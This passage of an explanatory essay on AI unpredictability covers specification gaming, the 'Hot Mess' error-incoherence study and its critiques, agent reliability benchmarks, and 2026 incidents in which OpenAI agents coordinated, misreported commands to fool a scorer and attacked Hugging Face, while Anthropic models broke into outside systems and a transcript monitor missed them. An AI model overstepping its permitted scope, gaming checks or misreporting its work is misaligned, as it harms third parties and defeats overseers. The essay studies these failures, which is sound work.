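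In one position, most players would have used a rook to press the attack on a weakened king, but AlphaZero moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters described some of these ideas as "not natural", but could appreciate them once they saw how play continued. A famous earlier case is the program AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and was exceptionally strong.

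These moves are good examples of unusual conduct within norms because they are rare, legal and understandable to someone who studies them. RandomBlue's blunders are equally rare and legal, but nobody could find a reason for them on the board.

### When the surprise is harmless

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make it impossible for AI to be completely safe, but people's inability to predict exact actions is not enough to establish this. If a chess program can only choose legal moves, its opponent is safe however brilliant the moves are, because no legal move can hurt anyone.

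Outside board games, how an agent reaches its goal matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's friend could get him to the airport on time by speeding through a pedestrian street. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. He does not show that the proportion is so high, but even a few such paths are enough to cause trouble if a capable agent might find them.

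An agent's skill makes an outcome more predictable only to people who know the agent's goal. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the better the friend knew the city, the more likely Yudkowsky would be to miss it. Yampolskiy notes that people may not know an AI system's overall goal precisely, or may be able to state it only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

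Mathematical proofs largely avoid both difficulties. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that people could trust without having foreseen the method, because a proof checker had accepted them. This program tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules of logic. The test is the same whether the system found a line by insight or by trying thousands of possibilities, and even if it was trying to mislead. People still need to confirm that the formal statement being proved expresses the theorem they had in mind, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

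Most errands have no such checker. The owner of the ink-buying agent can count the cartridges when they arrive, but cannot tell from the count whose account the agent used to buy them.

### Solutions that exploit the stated objective

Suppose the owner gives the agent access to the printer's settings and tells it never to let the ink gauge fall below 20%. The agent blocks every print job. The gauge stays at 80%, and the agent spends nothing and uses nobody else's account. It has met the stated objective without breaking any of the owner's written rules, but the owner would have forbidden this if they had thought of it.

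Whether the agent acted "within the rules" depends on which rules count. If only written rules count, blocking the print jobs is as innocent as the driver's detour. But prescriptive norms include many unwritten ones, such as that a printer should be able to print. Customers in Andrews's grocery store know not to sing an aria, though no notice forbids it. By that standard, the agent did something wrong, and its seemingly clever means served a high reading on the gauge rather than the owner's end.

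Brcic and Yampolskiy link this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. They list the law as unproven. It is a generalisation from experience and does not imply that every target will go wrong.

Chess mostly avoids this problem because its rules determine which moves are legal in every position. A queen sacrifice may shock the opponent, but it cannot break an unwritten rule. Someone still has to enforce the rules, though. Zhang and colleagues never told their models how the pieces move, and the models could propose illegal moves. The researchers counted a game as lost if a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

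A program may also have options outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but designers do misjudge what a system can reach, as they did in 2026 when AI agents broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The novice has reason to be confident that the program will not overturn the board only to the extent that the novice knows what it is connected to.

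The owner could add a rule after each unwelcome surprise, but this helps only with tricks that somebody has already seen. Listing what the agent may do is safer than listing what it may not. An agent allowed only to order from three named shops cannot block the print jobs. But it also cannot buy from the small stationer two towns away when all three have run out, so the owner loses some useful surprises along with the harmful ones.

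Another option is for the agent to describe any unusual plan and wait for approval. The owner can then refuse to let it block the print jobs, and accept the stationer. This works less well with a strongly uncontainable agent, although people can sometimes judge whether to allow a plan without understanding why it will work. An eleventh-century householder who saw the sketch of the air conditioner could have asked whether building it meant stealing the neighbour's copper, but would not have known to ask what might happen if the refrigerant leaked.

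## The view that AI failures are mostly erratic

An agent that blocks every print job to keep the ink gauge high fails the same way each time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher at Anthropic, doubts that very capable systems will usually fail so consistently. In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal tend to assume that it will also be "supercoherent", meaning that all its behaviour serves the goal. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, but they undermine their own plans and change their objectives over time. He calls humans a "hot mess", and his hot mess theory is that AI systems may also become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

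His first evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities: machine learning models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the entity does. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings reflect the opinions of 11 people, so they are weak evidence about how the entities behave.

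### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team. They wanted to know how much of a model's error comes from a consistent tendency towards the wrong result and how much comes from inconsistency between runs. To separate the two, they used a standard result from statistics:

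Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right answer, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

To score a model on a set of questions, the researchers divide its total variance by its total error. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time. A score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all its errors are departures from that average.

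Statisticians usually apply this formula to a model that they train several times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only the random element in its output and, for some tasks, the example questions in its prompt.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write an answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of answering B is 1² + 1² = 2.

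A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has an average answer of (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). If A is correct, the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from the average is 0.32 for each A answer and 0.72 for each B answer, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.

| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
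| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Error-incoherence does not measure how random a model is. The model that scatters its answers evenly is the most random of the three, yet its error-incoherence is lower than that of the model that picks only A or B.

Error-incoherence is also high whenever errors are rare. If a model gives the correct answer A with probability p and otherwise answers B, its variance is 2p(1 − p) and its total error is 2(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the first divided by the second, is p. A model that answers A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time therefore scores 0.99, even though it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong.

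### How the researchers measured it

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about what the model would do in situations that matter for safety, such as someone disconnecting it.

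The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers with each set. To check whether 30 was enough, they took 100 answers per question from o3-mini and found that the overall averages settled after around 30. Estimates for a single question can need more answers, because rare ones take longer to appear. If a model does something harmful in one run in 100, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will not include it.

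For the software repairs, they scored each attempt by which of the project's tests it passed. Suppose there are ten tests and every attempt fails two of them. If the same two fail each time, the squared bias is 0.2 and the variance is zero. If a random pair fails each time, the squared bias is 0.04, the variance is 0.16 and the error-incoherence is 0.8. An engineer could investigate the first problem by reading one failed attempt, but might be able to fix the second by trying again.

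The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different measure of error, based on the probability the model gave each option. The researchers also used squared error, as in the worked example, and found the same overall pattern.

### Longer reasoning

The most consistent finding was that errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal groups by how much a model wrote about them on average, and error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. In the software task, where they counted actions instead, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's rose more slowly from a higher level.

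Models tend to write more about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer answers show more error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* raises difficulty as a possible explanation and argues that the experiments, including this comparison, do not settle the matter.

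The comparison accounts for differences between questions, but it does not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. In some runs, a model may happen to start on an unpromising line of thought, which could both lengthen its reasoning and make its answers less consistent. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, its accuracy improved and its error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made models erratic, error-incoherence should have risen.

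### Larger models

The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose a little, though the trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate at every difficulty, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest questions.

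Results for other model families were mixed. On the hardest general knowledge questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) notes that error-incoherence fell with size in four of Gemma's five groups of questions, and accuses the researchers of emphasising the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The data support this second, more modest claim, and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as "inconsistent" in their summary.

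Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each model take 2,048 steps by itself. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

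RobertM objected that the small models ended up in the wrong place because they lacked the ability to follow the procedure, not because they had a different objective. A delivery driver who always stops at number 21 instead of number 12 because she misreads the list is as biased, in the statistical sense, as one who goes there on purpose to steal parcels. Sohl-Dickstein answered that he was unsure what distinction RobertM had in mind. The distinction matters for safety, however, because only the thief would resist correction.

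### Averaging several attempts

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether averaging answers reduces erratic errors. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as the theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same.

In the worked example, averaging four answers from the 60/40 model would cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. With 32 answers, the variance would be 0.015, and almost all the remaining error would be bias.

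This is harder to do with actions, because people often cannot undo them. The owner of the ink-buying agent would not want to place 32 orders and average them, but could have the agent draft several and place one only if most of the drafts agreed. That would probably catch a fault that scrambled the quantity.

### From erratic errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained into the system. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not think this would make AI safe, but they think it makes some problems relatively more urgent, especially training that rewards the wrong behaviour.

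Part of their argument is theoretical. They say that only a tiny share of possible systems steadily pursue a fixed goal, so nobody should expect a model to do so without a lot of effort. RobertM replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point is that every useful property takes work. AI companies are already working hard on systems that can complete long tasks, but Sohl-Dickstein answers that this work reduces total error and does not target the split between bias and variance. His reply is reasonable, but it means the forecast has to rest mainly on the measurements.

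One problem is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when variance and bias are both small. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has an error-incoherence of almost 1. He asks why that should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

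He is right that this would help, because copies that wanted different things would find it harder to work together towards a hidden aim. But high error-incoherence does not show that their aims differ. Suppose the ink-buying agent orders correctly in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other run it logs in to the relative's account to get the discount. If we count that run as a failure and the rest as successes, its error-incoherence is 0.99. Yet the agent may have the same reason and use the same method every time it breaks in.

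If a million households each ran this errand once and the runs were independent, there would be about 10,000 break-ins. The total would be easy to forecast, as with the insurer's drivers.

The measure also compares separate runs, but harm can come from a single run in which every step serves the same bad plan. One of the researchers acknowledged this difference in a reply to RobertM, saying that they had studied consistency across runs but not whether the errors within one run fit together. Someone investigating an actual incident, such as one of the 2026 intrusions, would mostly need to know the latter.

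### Choosing what counts as an error

Bias exists only relative to a target, so the choice of target can change the result completely. An agent that blocks every print job makes no errors if the target is an ink gauge above 20%, but if the target is a household that can print, all of its error is bias.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they worry that where people specify the objective badly, this gap will account for most of the error as models improve and the other sources of error shrink. So even on their account, very capable systems could fail in mostly consistent ways if people train them towards the wrong thing.

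RobertM also complains that the paper ignores schemers, AI systems that pretend to cooperate while pursuing a hidden aim. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome people did not want. This reply holds only if the tests include situations in which the schemer acts on its aim. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, researchers would see only its ordinary mistakes, which might well be erratic.

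The open-ended questions had no agreed right answer, so the researchers could not measure bias. Instead, they used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how much these lists varied. The lists generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. However, this measure also counts harmless differences. For example, a model might say "I would accept that decision" in one run and "That is up to you, though I would like to know why" in the next, and neither answer is a failure.

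The inconsistency is harder to dismiss on a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, where Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample. The researchers chose this question because it had some of the highest variance in the set, so it is not typical. But a developer who had asked it only once could have formed a confident but unfounded idea of how the model would react.

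The dispute changed how the researchers describe their work. One of them accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologised for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. The current abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence".

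A commenter on RobertM's post used Google to show why the word "coherent" matters. Google's parts probably work together less well than when it had fewer than ten employees, so it is less coherent in that sense, but it is far more capable. A powerful AI system could be disorganised in the same way and still be dangerous.

### How consistent agents are between runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in newer models, testing 15 released between early 2024 and May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier work had verified as free of errors.

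Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if all the attempts end the same way and 0 if they split evenly.

This measure treats success and failure alike, whereas error-incoherence does not. For a task that an agent can only pass or fail, error-incoherence under squared error equals the success rate, so the two measures can be compared directly:

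| Successes in five attempts | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Undefined, as there are no errors |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research team's online summary of its results, the agents' average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on about 75% to 80% of tasks, score between 0.81 and 0.87. But the least accurate agent, which succeeds on 17%, scores 0.80, because an agent that reliably fails also counts as consistent.

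Consistency depends heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* scores that model's consistency at 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, using a broader measure that also covers the agent's actions and costs. τ-bench tests customer service, where an agent has a limited set of possible actions, while GAIA's questions can send it onto the web, where it has many more.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. A skilled agent may reach the same result in different ways, so this variation is not necessarily a fault, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

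### Whether agents can tell when they have failed

An inconsistent agent would be less troublesome if it could warn its user which runs had gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. They then checked the ratings for calibration and for discrimination, which is whether the agent was more confident about its successes than its failures.

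An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. If it succeeds on 80% of its errands and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell from those reports which errands to check.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On the tracker, discrimination scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. These figures measure only how well the agents judge their own work, so a person with access to the logs, or a separate program trained to spot failures, might do better.

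The team also found a problem that none of these scores would have revealed. In many cases, an agent working on GAIA had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. The benchmark counted the result as a success, so this purposeful shortcut would have raised the agent's accuracy without adding to its bias or variance. The researchers blocked the main sites before producing their final results. They also warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

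### Whether newer models change the picture

AI companies have since replaced the models that Hägele and colleagues studied in the summer of 2025. The Princeton results, which run to May 2026, show accuracy rising faster than reliability. On τ-bench, the newest models were slightly more reliable than earlier ones. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

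This fits the prediction that greater capability will not get rid of erratic failures, but it does not show that failures are becoming more erratic. If an agent goes from succeeding in one of five attempts at a task to succeeding in four, its outcome consistency stays at 0.36 while its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Its remaining failures count as erratic because it now usually succeeds.

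## Whether harmful AI behaviour is erratic or purposeful: evidence from working agents

Benchmarks measure how often agents fail, but they seldom show what an agent was trying to do when it failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Investigators studied the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Their findings are relevant to both safety views described so far, which are that capable agents pursue predictable goals in surprising ways and that AI failures are mostly erratic.

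### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use one particular security flaw to extract a piece of secret data from a target program. This was unintentionally impossible in an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour with the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four of Hugging Face's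 private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret data for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. They held back because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining the data in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn more about it at Hugging Face.

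METR used AI analysts to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Helping other agents was a motive for 21.

The attack was purposeful but unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

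### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases involving its Claude models. Each model was instructed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
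|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The internet was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside party's system after its own target shut down | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | The company was real but part of the exercise |
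| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside party's machine after disabling its own target by accident | The machine belonged to the exercise |

Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 was the worst case. Researchers showed fresh copies of it each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the systems were real.

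Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the exercise. The OpenAI agents did coordinate, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, the agents deliberately misreported commands. The misreported commands were small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people.

### Whether the agents would do it again

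Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts to see whether they would make the same choices. When restarted just before it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. When evidence that the internet was real was added, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but how often it acted hardly changed. The model's choice varied a good deal between runs, but it consistently disregarded the evidence.

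The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seems, because it was much harder to reproduce than the model's original mistake. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it decided to stop, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The mistake, concluding that the internet was simulated, recurred in 75% of reruns.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would be slightly more likely than not to stop within 130 actions. Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

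The four runs of Opus 4.7 were largely similar, and in all of them the model mistook the same real company for the target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a different setting, during tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

METR could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers, so the closest available evidence is what happened before and during the attack. Agents had already improvised a message board in May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system they were using to exchange messages, which erased those messages, but the agents started exchanging them again within two days of the tests resuming.

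Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the main message board quickly joined the attack. The agents read one another's messages, and one agent's idea could sway hundreds of others, so their decisions were not independent. Even so, it would be hard to explain so many similar decisions as separate random faults.

### Aims, rules and the agents' own control

Many of the OpenAI agents recognised that they were breaking a rule. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one target. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

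A few agents did act on their objections. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). As a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the login details that helped start the attack. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, but none of the agents did.

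The rule was less explicit in the Anthropic cases, because the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. A careful agent would still have asked whether it had permission to attack a company it believed to be real. Opus 4.7 raised the question in only 1.5% of reruns.

However, the agent's behaviour did change when it was clearly told not to access the system. In the original situation, it took some action involving the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

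Mythos 5 responded less reliably. When researchers told it clearly that a system was on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time when it had read it three turns earlier.

Both models responded to reasons, so by Fischer and Ravizza's standard they had some control over what they did, unlike the van driver during her seizure. Mythos 5 recognised a reason that then lost its influence as the model kept working, which was a weakness in its control.

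These results also show that people could have controlled both models, at least for a while, by giving them a clear instruction at the right moment, but nobody was there to do so during the incidents.

### Who saw it coming, and who could have stopped it

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. This resembles the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect, but only the combination of circumstances was unusual. Most agents in that situation did the same thing for similar reasons.

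OpenAI had also seen parts of the combination before. In May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of these messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July after some security fixes. The company now says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was foreseeable.

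Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert the previous day, and then stopped the tests. For most of this time, OpenAI had lost outside control because it had not noticed the problem, not because the agents were resisting shutdown. That might soon have changed, since by 19 July agents running another unreleased model had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

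The attack surprised even people who study such risks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes that she had wrongly assumed that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted to steal answer keys. She had not expected them to put their own tasks at risk to help others.

This only partly supports the view that capable agents surprise people in their means but not their ends. It was easy to guess that agents taking a test would want to pass it, but much harder to guess that they would attack another company to learn about a check that did not exist, or that some would accept failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

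Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but its pre-release tests did not reveal anything this severe. It had never tested them on a security exercise that had some signs of being real and others of being simulated, and that could not be solved within the limits set for it.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One system that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The bias that weakened the model's own control could therefore also have weakened outside control.

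### Slips during the work

Some failures in the same investigations do look erratic. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. This served no apparent aim, since it made the task impossible. The model then tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It broke into an outside party's machine only later, in search of the secret information.

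The first part of that run was a slip and the second was purposeful, so neither label fits the whole incident. The failure of outside control was also odd, because the model was trying to stop and the people running the test had not given it a working way to do so.

METR had trouble with its own agents while investigating OpenAI's. Because the transcripts were so long, it delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and METR's staff did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Both mistakes were failures of accuracy with no obvious purpose. METR does not say whether the agents would have repeated them, so they may be less random than they look.

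Other mistakes by METR's agents followed a pattern. The agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Running the analysis several times would probably expose a difference that an agent had invented, but would be less likely to correct this tendency.

The agents attacking Hugging Face also made mistakes. Some built alarms to tell the others when the scorer ran, then set them off by accident and apologised. Others appear to have crashed their own runs. These failures did not stop the collective effort, because many other agents were working towards the same goal. Erratic errors may therefore offer less protection when large groups of agents share a goal.

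### What incidents cannot show

The summer's break-ins do not show that most AI failures are purposeful. Breaking into a company takes many steps in a workable order, which random errors would almost never produce. Serious break-ins therefore tend to look purposeful, even if most failures are slips that someone quietly corrects.

People also tend to look for dramatic cases. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, invited the public to submit reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 submissions. A collection like this can show that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is.

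Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as those in the seven runs it already knew about. The search covered many kinds of work, and most of those runs probably never presented the same temptation, so the risk can't be calculated as seven in 481 million. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution that its first three incidents were not a "controlled, experimental comparison".

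The evidence about motives is also indirect. The Anthropic and METR investigations show what the agents did much more firmly than why they did it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) took the models' statements that they were in a simulation as a sign that they believed it. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. METR's figures for the 100 agents come from AI analysts, whose work METR did not have time to inspect carefully. The analysts also used one of the models that took part in the attack.

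METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how the motives behind them arose, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Repeated trials would show how often a failure occurs and which conditions change it. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

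Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If we count each harmful run as an error, error-incoherence is 0.18 for Mythos 5 and nearly 0.7 for the newer models. Yet in every harmful run by the newer models, the model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

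In this experiment, however, the models were right that their surroundings were simulated, and the program running the tests was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The rates may therefore be a poor guide to what the models would do on the real internet.

In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained in ways that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that training can produce a tendency to attack, and it fits OpenAI's finding that cheating had increased during the training that led up to the incident.

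Impossible tasks are another likely cause. Anthropic reran its research model from the point where its target had shut down, but told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

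## How people judge unexpected acts by humans and machines

Anthropic could rerun its models hundreds of times before deciding what a surprising act showed about them. Most people who hear about such an act know of only that one instance, but often assign blame or credit anyway.

Psychologists disagreed for some time about how surprise affects these judgements. Most theories predict that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome if her action was unexpected. In 2015, however, Johnson and Rips reported experiments in which a person chose between options with different chances of success. When things went well, participants held her more responsible if she had picked the best option than if she had picked an inferior one that happened to work.

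Suppose the dispatcher has not heard about the bridge and thinks the village road is usually slow, but the parcels arrive on time. Most theories predict that the driver will get extra credit because her route was unexpected. Johnson and Rips's results suggest that she will get less credit because the route looked like a poor choice.

### The goalkeeper and the spinner

Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever*, argue that surprise matters because of what it reveals about the person. They begin with Jens Lehmann, the German goalkeeper who saved two penalties against Argentina at the 2006 World Cup after someone handed him a note on where each player was likely to shoot. If he had dived against the note's advice and still saved the ball, people might well have concluded that he was exceptionally good at reading strikers. But someone who bets on the less likely colour in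 a game of chance and wins has probably just been lucky.

In their first experiment, 41 people judged goalkeepers and 42 judged contestants in a game show. Each goalkeeper knew how often the striker shot to each side, for example 80% right and 20% left. Each contestant predicted which of two colours a spinner would land on, with similar odds. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame each player deserved for a failure, or how much credit for a success.

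In both games, participants blamed a player more for failing if the player had gone against the odds. Goalkeepers also got more credit for a save if they had dived towards the less likely corner, but contestants got less credit for a correct prediction if they had picked the less likely colour.

The second experiment repeated the first with 82 new people, again split between the games. This time, the researchers told them that there were three types of player. Average players go by the odds, skilled players can tell what is about to happen, and unskilled players wrongly think that they can. The average ratings were:

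| Chance that the choice would succeed | Blame, goalkeeper | Credit, goalkeeper | Blame, contestant | Credit, contestant |
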